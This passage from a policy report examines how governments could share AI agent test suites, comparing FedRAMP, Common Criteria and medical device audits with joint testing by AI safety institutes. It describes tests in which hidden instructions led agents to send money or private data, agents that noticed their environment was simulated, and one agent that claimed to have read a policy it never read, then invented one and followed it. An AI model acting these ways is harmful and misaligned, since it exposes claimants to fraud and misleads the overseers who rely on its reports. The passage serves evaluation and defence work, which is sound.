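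Agencies must report how often others reuse their code and whether anyone maintains it. This requirement would be worth copying for any pool of tests, because counting uploads instead would reward agencies for filling a repository with suites that nobody runs.

### What another country can copy

Other countries can reuse the code in a test suite, much as they did Notify's. A dummy mail tool that stores letters works in any country, and so does a program that checks whether the agent opened the wrong person's file. Given GSA's experience, the suite's developers should publish these as separate components, so that a ministry can use the mail tool without also taking a model of the American benefits system.

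The tasks are harder to move because they depend on national law, forms and language. In Task 118, the agent should ask about a savings account that the claimant recently closed. If the ministry abroad translates the task perfectly but its benefit ignores savings, the agent should process the claim without asking about the account. Under the original marking rules, the ministry would fail an agent for applying the law correctly.

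Someone who knows the local law therefore has to work out the right answer to every task again. If adapting a task costs half the $500 assumed earlier for a new one, a ministry that copies 400 tasks would pay $100,000 instead of $200,000. GSA underestimated the work of adapting Notify, so the ministry should adapt 20 tasks first and see how long they take.

Some tasks need much less adaptation. Almost any government would want to know whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a letter or treats an empty database field as a missing document. Tasks that test for these errors would make a good common core for several countries, although each would still have to translate the letters and check that they look realistic.

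### How copied suites drift apart

Two copies of a test quickly stop being comparable. Suppose two countries start with the same 200 secret claims, and each replaces its own random quarter of the set every year to limit leaks. Each original claim has about a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) of remaining in both copies after one year. After three years, only about 18% of the original claims, or 36, remain in both. If an agent passed 33 of those 36, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate would be about 78% to 97%.

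The overall scores would be misleading too. Suppose an agent passes 92% of the original claims, but one country writes harder replacements and the agent passes only 80% of those. After three years, 42% of that country's set is original, so the agent scores about 85%. A buyer comparing this with the old score would think the agent had got worse, when only the test had changed.

One body could avoid both problems by replacing the common tasks for everyone at the same time and numbering each version. Countries could still add tasks on their own law and score them separately. They would need to agree on far less than departments that share a whole office system. For the UK's five planned shared service centres, departments have to align their procedures, definitions and data standards, according to the National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026). The strategy dates from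 2018, and the government aims to have all five centres running by 2028.

### Where tests differ from ordinary code

Notify sends messages just as well with its code public. Public Digital says one advantage of separate copies is that a problem in one country's version doesn't affect the others. Secret tests lack that protection, because if one country leaks its copy of the common tasks, the scores become unreliable in every country that uses them.

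Errors in a test are also easier to miss than errors in a messaging service. When a text isn't delivered, somebody complains, and the Notify team has used such complaints to improve the product. But a wrongly marked task still produces a plausible score. Vendors will challenge marks that wrongly fail their agents, but have little reason to report those that wrongly pass them. If the testing body corrects only the errors that vendors report, scores will gradually rise. The sample that caseworkers re-mark should therefore include passes as well as failures.

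Different parts of the suite therefore call for different models of sharing.

| Part of the suite | Who may have it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools and scoring programs | Anyone | One public team; others may copy and adapt them |
| Practice tasks | Anyone | Each country adapts its own set |
| Secret tasks on national law | The national testing body | The same body, which runs them for all agencies in the country |
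| Secret tasks common to several countries | One joint testing body | The same body, paid for by the member governments |

The joint body could adopt NIIS's two levels of membership. Member governments would pay for the secret tasks and decide together when to replace them. Partners, including states and regions, could have their agents tested without seeing the tasks. Some partners may need permission first. For example, GSA could offer Notify.gov to states and cities only for federally funded programmes, and only with the approval of the federal department that funded the programme.

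The members should commit money for several years at a time. When Notify.gov lost its staff, it closed, so its users knew they had to find something else. But a test suite that loses its staff can keep producing scores for years after its tasks have leaked and the law they rely on is out of date, and its users may not notice.

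## When have governments accepted each other's security and safety assessments?

Governments already accept each other's assessments of cloud services, IT security products and medical device factories. Three such schemes save a lot of repeated work, but none shows whether a product is safe for a particular buyer's use. Officials sometimes act as if they did. In one US case, agencies across the government adopted a product while reviewers still couldn't tell how secure it was.

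Recognition means that one public body accepts another's assessment in place of all or part of its own. It matters a lot whether it accepts evidence or a verdict. Agency A's scores and logs from 2,000 runs of the benefits agent are evidence, and Agency B can work out which of them still apply to an agent with wider permissions. If Agency A provides just a verdict, such as a statement that the agent is fit for benefits work, Agency B can only accept or reject it.

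### How US agencies reuse a cloud assessment

The US government set up FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. GSA runs the programme. Agencies and outside assessors check services against a common set of security controls, and officials use the results to decide what risk to accept, according to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*.

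Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023) requires an agency to check whether a cloud service already has a FedRAMP authorisation before it starts its own assessment. If the service has one, the agency must use the existing assessment as far as practicable, and the law presumes that the assessment is adequate. An agency that finds the material wholly or substantially deficient must document why. The agency then issues its own "authorization to operate", in which a named official accepts the risk of running the system, and sends GSA a copy.

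The presumption covers the assessment but not the decision to use the service. Each agency remains responsible for the security of its own systems, and its head can demand more where there is a "demonstrable need". FedRAMP tells agencies that the first agency to approve a service does not accept the risk for the whole government. Under its guidance on certified services, each agency is responsible for the information it processes, the configuration it selects and the integrations it switches on. FedRAMP also advises practical checks, such as confirming that the required logs arrive and that staff can carry out the recovery procedures.

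Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, an agency may not require material beyond the standard package from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This protects vendors from answering slightly different questionnaires for every customer, but a cautious official who wants more material has more paperwork to do than one who accepts the package as it is.

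The legal presumption may be short-lived, because these sections of the law expire on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews them (FedRAMP, 2022).

### How much reuse, and how much delay?

Agencies did reuse assessments. GAO reported in 2019 that 24 large agencies had 926 authorisations through FedRAMP, up from 390 two years earlier. Most of the 926 probably reused an existing assessment, because only a little more than 350 cloud services had completed the programme even by late 2024. However, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use FedRAMP.

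Nobody outside government can easily work out how much money reusing assessments saves. The calculation requires the number of agencies using each assessment and the cost of repeating it. FedRAMP proposed that companies report their assessment costs but dropped the idea in February 2026 after public comments. In July, according to its change log, FedRAMP stopped publishing its reuse figures. A pool of agent tests should publish both numbers, or it will have trouble defending its budget.

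The main complaint about FedRAMP has been delay. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in autumn 2024, when final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two. In summer 2024, more than 75 services that an agency had already authorised were waiting for FedRAMP's review, and the programme had averaged fewer than 50 authorisations a year for five years (FedRAMP, 2025). If the vendor of the benefits agent updates it six times a year, a year-long review would describe a product six releases out of date.

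### FedRAMP 20x and AI services

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of the FedRAMP program. Under the older process, Rev5, a company usually needed an agency to sponsor it. An outside assessor wrote a test plan and a report with an overall recommendation, the agency made its decision, and FedRAMP then reviewed the file. Under 20x, a company can apply without a sponsor, but it has to show that its service achieves a list of security outcomes, using automated checks where it can.

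FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* also changes the assessor's job. Assessors are to verify that a company's security practices work and explain their findings to FedRAMP, but no longer recommend for or against certification, which FedRAMP previously called "authorization". FedRAMP makes that decision.

Certificates now come in four classes, from A for new entrants to D, which FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot late that year. FedRAMP granted the first full Class C certificate, for mid-level services, only in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether 20x will be both faster and sound. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications in June 2027 and keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028.

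FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise "conversational AI engines" for routine use by federal workers if they offered features such as single sign-on, kept customers' data separate and could meet the 20x requirements within two months. Each service also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. None of the criteria covers whether the AI's answers are right or whether hidden text can mislead it.

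Even authorisations in the priority lane were delayed. OpenAI planned to complete the first level for ChatGPT Enterprise by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected the first three AI authorisations in January, according to its *AI in Action* (2025). A six-week government shutdown accounts for some of the delay.

Under the redesign, companies also no longer owe 30 days' notice before every significant change, only before "transformative" ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). In *Significant Change Notifications*, its guidance for the pilot, FedRAMP expects officials to allow for the risk that companies will change a service without asking first. That is reasonable for security patches, which should not be delayed for approval.

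These rules do not cover every way an AI agent can change. They count a change as significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. If a new model version made the benefits agent refuse more claims but handle the data exactly as before, the vendor could plausibly treat the change as not significant. FedRAMP certification is good evidence about how a vendor protects claimants' data, but a benefits office needs its own contract terms on changes in the agent's behaviour.

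### Security certificates across borders

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and encrypted drives. A laboratory evaluates the product, usually at the vendor's expense, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Governments that join the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

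Evaluations come in seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, but the product isn't necessarily more secure. Under the original arrangement of 2000, members recognised certificates up to EAL4.

Members cut back this recognition in 2014. They now fully recognise a certificate if the laboratory tested the product against a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product that governments, vendors and laboratories write together. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, states that without such a profile, members recognise the certificate only up to EAL2 plus the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws. A product that passed at EAL4 at home may therefore count as only EAL2 abroad. The standard describes EAL2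 as "a low to moderate level of independently assured security".

The official reason was to make evaluations comparable. Without a joint profile, the vendor largely chooses which security claims the laboratory tests, so two firewalls certified at the same level may have passed quite different evaluations. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) argues that joint profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. All the members agreed on that, but two objected to the EAL2 limit.

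*Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by the testing company atsec, suggests more bluntly that some nations had stopped trusting other nations' certificates at the levels they used to accept. This is the opinion of a laboratory with business to lose, but it fits what the members did. The paper also points out that a government that needs more than EAL2 for a product with no joint profile has to get the extra assurance outside the arrangement and can't share the cost.

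The arrangement still makes exceptions for national security. A member can decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with the member's laws, particularly for uses that involve classified information. Governments can therefore repeat the evaluation where a mistake would probably harm them most.

Some members have also stopped issuing certificates while continuing to accept them. The UK did so in 2019, saying that product evaluation was becoming less relevant to its security and that demand from British buyers and developers was limited. New Zealand followed in 2021. The five countries that joined between December 2024 and August 2025 all joined as consumers, which accept other members' certificates but do not issue their own. Small countries gain a lot from this arrangement, but a government without its own evaluators is less able to notice when another country's evaluators have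 done a poor job.

In the EU, a common scheme has replaced the national ones, which have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*.

### One factory audit for several regulators

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, several regulators use one audit of a device manufacturer. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and started the full programme in 2017. The EU, the UK and the World Health Organization have taken part as observers.

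An auditing company visits the manufacturer and examines how it designs, makes and corrects its devices. The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, the industry's international quality standard, and the additional legal requirements of each member country where the manufacturer sells. The auditor grades each failure and must warn the regulators within five working days if it finds a very serious one. It returns every year and does a full audit every third year.

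The regulators use the same report differently. Since 2019, Canada has required manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to take part. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. The audit does not approve any device for sale, so a country can share it and still decide which devices can be sold there.

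Evidence on the programme's effects is limited. The participating regulators evaluated the pilot themselves and concluded in 2017 that the programme was viable. They showed that companies would take part and that regulators could use the reports, but not that devices became safer or that a paid auditor finds as many faults as a regulator's inspector would.

### The schemes compared

| | FedRAMP | Common Criteria | Medical device audit |
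|---|---|---|---|
| What do members recognise? | An assessment, which each agency uses in its own decision | A certificate, which is a verdict | An audit report, which each regulator interprets |
| Who approves the testers? | FedRAMP | The national body that issues the certificate; other members check that body | The regulators jointly |
| Who pays the testers? | The cloud company | Usually the vendor | The manufacturer |
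| What happens after an update? | The company classifies the change; only "transformative" ones need 30 days' notice | Minor changes can keep the certificate; major ones need a new evaluation | The auditor returns yearly; each regulator has its own rules for changed devices |
| How does a member withdraw trust? | The agency warns FedRAMP and cancels its own authorisation | It declines certificates in the excepted cases, or leaves | It inspects the factory itself; the regulators can jointly drop an auditor |

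In all three cases, the company under assessment pays the tester. The government doesn't have to fund the testing, but this arrangement creates a conflict of interest that a levy on agent contracts would avoid.

The medical regulators have the best way of withdrawing trust, because a regulator with doubts can send its own inspectors without leaving the programme. A member of the Common Criteria arrangement has fewer options for an ordinary product, which may help explain why the members lowered the limit for everybody.

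Certificates can also stay listed after the evaluation or monitoring behind them has ended. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Path* allows a service to stay on FedRAMP's public list as certified when no federal body is monitoring it, with a warning in the "Additional Information" field. Common Criteria certificates stay on the main list for five years, which would be far too long for an agent's score.

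### Does recognition make buyers careless?

One objection to recognition is that buyers stop checking a product once somebody else has approved it. The best evidence for this comes from ProPublica's March 2026 investigation of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, which put it on FedRAMP's public list as "in process". FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. They did not get the detail they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023, after 480 hours of review. By the summer of 2024, other agencies had adopted the service, taking the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards.

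A new team restarted the review in 2024 but got through only two of the many services in the package. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a note about unknown risks, largely because refusing would have disrupted agencies that already used it. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that its authorised products meet the requirements.

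The outside assessors did not prevent this. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted they could not get the information needed for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, stands by its recommendation of the product and denies that it would approve something it could not fully vet.

Governments could share evidence and keep their verdicts to themselves, but that wouldn't ensure that each buyer judges the product for itself. FedRAMP already works this way on paper. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Many agencies don't have the staff to go through that information, so they rely on the product being on the list. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* cites a March 2026 report by the government's inspectors general that found many agencies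 failing to meet their responsibilities for cloud services.

The reply works better for medical devices because the regulators have inspectors who can read an audit report critically and visit the factory if they don't believe it. Providing evidence without a verdict is an improvement only if the recipient has people who can use it.

Even so, sharing the evidence as well as the verdict gives other agencies a chance to spot something the tester missed. Suppose Agency A's test has missed a serious flaw and nine other agencies receive the full logs. If all nine read them and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If only two read them, it is 19%. If Agency A sends only its conclusion, the chance is close to zero. The other agencies benefit only if the one that notices tells them.

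A pool can make careless acceptance less likely by requiring each recipient to write down which results it relies on, how its own configuration differs and what it has tested itself. It can also give temporary approvals a firm end date, so that a product does not become too widespread to refuse. FedRAMP's new rules partly do this by advising agencies not to use a Class A service for more than 12 months. But they make an exception for a company that is "actively seeking" a higher class, which could last for years, since Microsoft spent most of five years seeking authorisation for GCC High.

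The pool should also leave out the presumption of adequacy for claims about an agent's behaviour. The presumption makes sense for facts that are the same for every customer, such as how the vendor encrypts stored data, but much less sense for a claim that the agent won't send wrongful letters, because that depends on permissions each agency sets.

### What Agency B and the ministry could accept

If the benefits agent runs on a certified cloud service, Agency B can accept the existing security assessment and check its own settings. It can't accept Agency A's conclusion that the agent is safe to deploy, because its own agent has wider permissions. Agency B might record its decision as follows:

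> We accept the vendor's cloud security assessment and have checked our own access settings and logs. We used Agency A's results of 6 May to decide what to test, but do not rely on them as proof of accuracy. We tested record changes and automatic letters ourselves. This decision lapses when the vendor changes the model, or after six months.

FedRAMP's presumption binds only US agencies, and only federal officials and their contractors have access to the FedRAMP repository of assessment files. The ministry abroad would therefore have to ask the vendor for the file and judge it under its own security law. If its country belongs to the Common Criteria arrangement, the ministry could accept certificates for components such as the firewall or the encryption hardware, but those certificates would not cover the agent's decisions.

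The ministry could make better use of the test evidence. It runs the same model version as Agency B, and its database is read-only. Agency B's hidden-text attack spoiled some drafts even when the database was read-only, so the ministry should treat this result as a warning about its own agent and repeat the attack in its own language. If it had received only the verdict that Agency B's agent had failed, it might have blamed that agent's wider permissions and assumed its own agent was safe.

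An audit modelled on the medical programme would suit both buyers. One auditor could examine how the vendor tests new versions, tells customers about changes and restores an old version when a new one goes wrong. These procedures are probably much the same for every customer. The auditor could add questions that each country's law requires. Agency B and the ministry would each get the full report and decide separately whether to keep using the agent.

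## What do AI safety institutes test together, and what do they share?

AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI, share a lot about how to test agents but little that a buyer could use to judge a product. In their joint tests, they hide the models' names and build their own simple agents. The tests still help buyers by showing how much a result can change when a second country runs the same test. In the clearest case, one institute found a model's behaviour fully safe in 57% of runs and the other in 35%.

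### The network

The institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. At their first meeting they promised to share research findings, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate", according to Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). The phrase "as appropriate" lets each institute decide how much to share.

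In December 2025 CAISI, the US member, hosted a meeting in San Diego where the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said the new name reflected a stronger focus on the science of measurement. The UK became the network's coordinator. NIST, CAISI's parent body, said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

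The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on models. It doesn't cover how to write a test, how to interpret the results, red-teaming or tests of agents, although the members think many of its practices apply to agents. They plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, a benefits office that wants to test an agent will get more help from the network's experiments than from its guidance.

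### How the institutes tested agents

The network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, both of which tested models in conversation. The members learned that small changes in method can greatly affect results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which they gave the models tools and studied how to test agents. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission participated. The US did not take part, although some of the testers used CAISI's version of a cybersecurity benchmark.

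Singapore led the first of two strands, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two models as agents, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller one that anyone can download (Model B). Each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to steal money could not do so.

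In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user made a harmless request, but the agent came across a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a third party. It failed if it obeyed the instruction, even partly, or if it refused the user's request. A third group required ordinary care. For example, a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password.

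Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. In English, the two together passed about 40%. On the combinations of model and risk where the agents did best, they passed 60% to 70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversation.

The 60% failure rate on English tasks includes harmless tasks that agents failed because they couldn't use the tools properly, so it doesn't measure how often they did something harmful. Such failures occurred in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. A benefits office needs separate rates for tool failures and harmful actions, because failing to open a file wastes a caseworker's time, while emailing it to a stranger may expose a claimant to fraud.

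The comparison with conversation is also rough, because the two exercises used different models and topics. Seah and colleagues caution that they were mainly concerned with method, and they treat the gap only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe. Each agent attempted each task once, so a pass rate near 50% for one model in one language has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The tests took place in 2025, and newer models may do better.

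Model A did better in English than in most other languages, but Model B did not. A ministry that works in another language therefore can't estimate a model's performance by subtracting a fixed amount from its English score, and has to test in its own language.

### Checking the automatic scores

People marked the agents' behaviour in every language, and the institutes compared these marks with those of two judge models. One judge disagreed with the people on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, averaged across languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient. They classified one task as harmless even though it asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account. They also passed some agents that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question.

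The disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If countries share a suite but rely on a judge model to mark it, some of the difference between their scores will come from the judge. A country whose own staff re-mark a sample should publish how often the staff disagreed with the judge.

Translation also caused problems. The institutes translated 132 tools into each of eight languages and had to decide which parts of the code to translate. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. In the scores, that failure would have looked like a weakness of the agent.

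Some agents also identified the environment as fake. One filled in a false application for a social security number while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English, Model A did this at least twice and Model B at least five times. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this to the design of the tools, which agencies could improve by copying the formats of real software.

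### The cybersecurity strand

In the second strand, led by the UK, the institutes studied which test settings affect an agent's score. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, normally with ten attempts at each puzzle. They then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success, and doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process added almost no successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. However, the testers tried few variations, and these models failed most of the harder puzzles whatever the settings, so a buyer shouldn't assume that instructions never matter. As noted earlier, Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording could lower an agent's performance.

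Repeating the attempts was worthwhile because Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on the easier benchmark in some attempts but not in others. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This supports running each ordinary benefit claim five times, as Agency A did, though rare attacks need many more runs.

The testers also found bugs in their own simulated computers, which the agents ran into on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores, and a buyer who received only the scores could not have known this.

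Even the published accounts of the strand disagree about which model got worse when testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. The full report identifies Model E, but UK AISI's summary identifies Model F. A tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model. Institutes could prevent such mix-ups by publishing the test logs with the results.

### When two countries ran the same test

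Singapore and South Korea then tested whether agents leak data during routine office work, when nobody is attacking them. The tasks included handling a refund, scheduling a meeting and setting up a new employee's accounts. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 such scenarios, which each institute ran ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs.

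To make the marking less subjective, the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 conditions for each task. They based these on factual questions, such as whether any email disclosed a password-like key, rather than vague ones, such as whether any email disclosed sensitive information. A run counted as fully safe only if it met every safety condition that applied.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
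|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, closed | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| Large, open | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Small, open | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order but gave them very different scores. Each scored the large closed model about 21 points higher than the large open one. A buyer who saw only Singapore's score for the open model (36%) and Korea's score for the closed one (35%) would have thought the two were about equally safe.

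Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in setup and scaffolding. The institutes had agreed on the scenarios and the main test settings, but each used its own servers and prompts. This is strong evidence for sharing the configuration with every score, and it fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that rankings are more reliable than scores. The test used only 11 scenarios, so the exact size of the gap could easily change in another test.

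An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. In Korea, 82% of the safety conditions for the small model were never tested, because the model failed before the step where it could have leaked anything. The institutes left such conditions out of the safety score and reported how many there were. Agencies should do the same, so that an agent that fails to send any letter isn't scored as safe for not sending a wrong one.

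An agent got an error when it tried to read the company's policy on sharing customer data. It claimed it had read the policy, then invented one and followed it. This failure would worry any benefits office, and an agency could test for it by making the relevant guidance unavailable in some runs.

### Access to unreleased models

Institutes often test models before release, and so far they have mostly needed the developers' consent. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, eight large developers agreed to let the UK institute test their models before release, but the institute then struggled to get access, according to *The Logic*. The US institute announced understandings with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Canada's institute has since signed a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

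This dependence limits what an institute can share. Thurnherr argues that a company may withhold information if it thinks an institute has shared too much, and that an institute without legal powers can do little about it. Thurnherr would therefore keep results on a model out of the network until the model is released, then decide case by case whether to share them. A trusted ally might get them earlier.

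Institutes can publish some findings on named models. In October 2026, for example, the UK institute published an investigation of a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. But the network's members withheld the names of all the models in their third exercise, and Singapore and Korea did the same in their follow-up. Anonymity probably makes it easier to discuss failures without disputes with developers. It also prevents a buyer from learning whether its benefits agent uses the model that leaked a password.

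An agency that buys an AI agent has more bargaining power than a safety institute because it can make the right to share test results a condition of the contract, and choose another vendor if the company refuses.

### The secret US framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing the most capable models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The NSA, which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to qualify, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

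Developers can give the government access to such a model, under confidentiality terms, for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out a mandatory licence, as Tech Policy Press reported, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is close to one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July.

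The administration finished its framework for testing AI models by the August deadline but wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

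The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep the test items secret, but hiding the programme's rules is much harder to justify. Other governments can't decide how far to rely on an American test if they don't know what it covers or who has taken it. Even if they could see the results, a benefits office would learn very little about wrongful refusals from a test of hacking skill.

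### Outside audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with Trump on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

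Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the early audits may differ a lot between companies. If the audits cover how a company handles updates, agencies could share the findings much as medical regulators share a factory audit. But an agency would need to read the auditor's report, which a company that hires its own auditor may want to keep private.

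### What buyers still lack

The institutes know about the gap between their tests and what buyers need. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that much evaluation research is about models, while people use complete systems with their own data, tools and safeguards. It advises evaluators to reproduce all of these in the test, along with the system's memory of past interactions. It also acknowledges that results for complete systems are hard to compare across deployments, and calls for shared reporting standards.

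Singapore has tried a more practical approach with companies, through a pilot in which the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 testing firms (*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*). The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for offensive content in applications open to the public. They mostly used test data specific to each application (*Testing Real-World Generative AI systems*, 2025). This supports the case for local testing and suggests that a common suite for very different uses would have limited value.

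The table shows what the institutes' work offers Agency B, which is about to let its benefits agent send letters without approval.

| Evidence | What the institutes do | What Agency B could use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Adapt public benchmarks; Singapore has published its tasks and testing software from the follow-up with Korea | Ideas for simulated email and database tools, but not benefit claims |
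| Results | Publish joint results without the models' names | A warning about how often judge models make mistakes, but no score for its product |
| Findings | Publish general patterns of failure | Types of failure to look for in its own agent |
| Incident reports | Contribute to work on common definitions and reporting | General lessons, where institutes publish them |

In the US, CAISI's agreement with GSA could help close this gap, because it connects an institute with the body that buys for federal agencies. Other governments could ask their institutes to help buyers by checking that the common suite measures what it should and rerunning a few of the tests that agencies report. Agencies would still do most of the testing, since a small institute can't examine every configuration.

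On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools, red-teaming protocols and stress-test results.

Only four of the network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. The US did not, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The signatories were mainly concerned with the most advanced models and set no deadline for the repository. If they add fields for an agent's tools and permissions to the standard format, buyers could use it too. Sierra Leone and Bahrain, which signed but don't belong to the network, would probably gain the most, because they could not afford to produce the evidence themselves.

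### Could shared evidence help attackers?

Sharing evidence with more governments makes a leak more likely. Thurnherr points out that testers sometimes need special methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and that criminals could use the same methods. Even if the method is left out, a result can show an attacker or a rival state which approach is worth trying.

This is a strong argument against sharing everything, but most evidence about a benefits agent is far less dangerous than a test of weapons knowledge. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the average cost per claim or the share of drafts with a wrong date. The exact wording of hidden text that can alter a benefit record would help an attacker, so it should go to far fewer people.

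Canada's institute recommends that evaluators decide what to share based on who will receive it (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute). The public would get enough detail to understand a result but not to repeat an attack. Trusted governments could get more under suitable controls, and the developer might need full details to fix the fault. Where evaluators can't release the test items, they could describe how they made them and provide artificial examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes a similar division for biology tests, which suggests that leading developers accept the principle.

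Governments can also share information through channels they already trust. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to share more about AI risks, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The UK and Canada will also explore coordinated evaluations. Five Eyes channels suit reports of unfixed flaws, but they would be a poor way to send routine scores because few benefits officials have the clearance to read intelligence reports and most countries are outside the alliance.

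### National rivalry

Governments also want their own AI companies to win. A government with early access to a model may not want foreign officials to learn what the model can do, and a government with a national champion may hesitate to publish failures in that company's product. CAISI says it aims to advocate for US interests, so other members can reasonably ask how it would handle a bad result for an American product.

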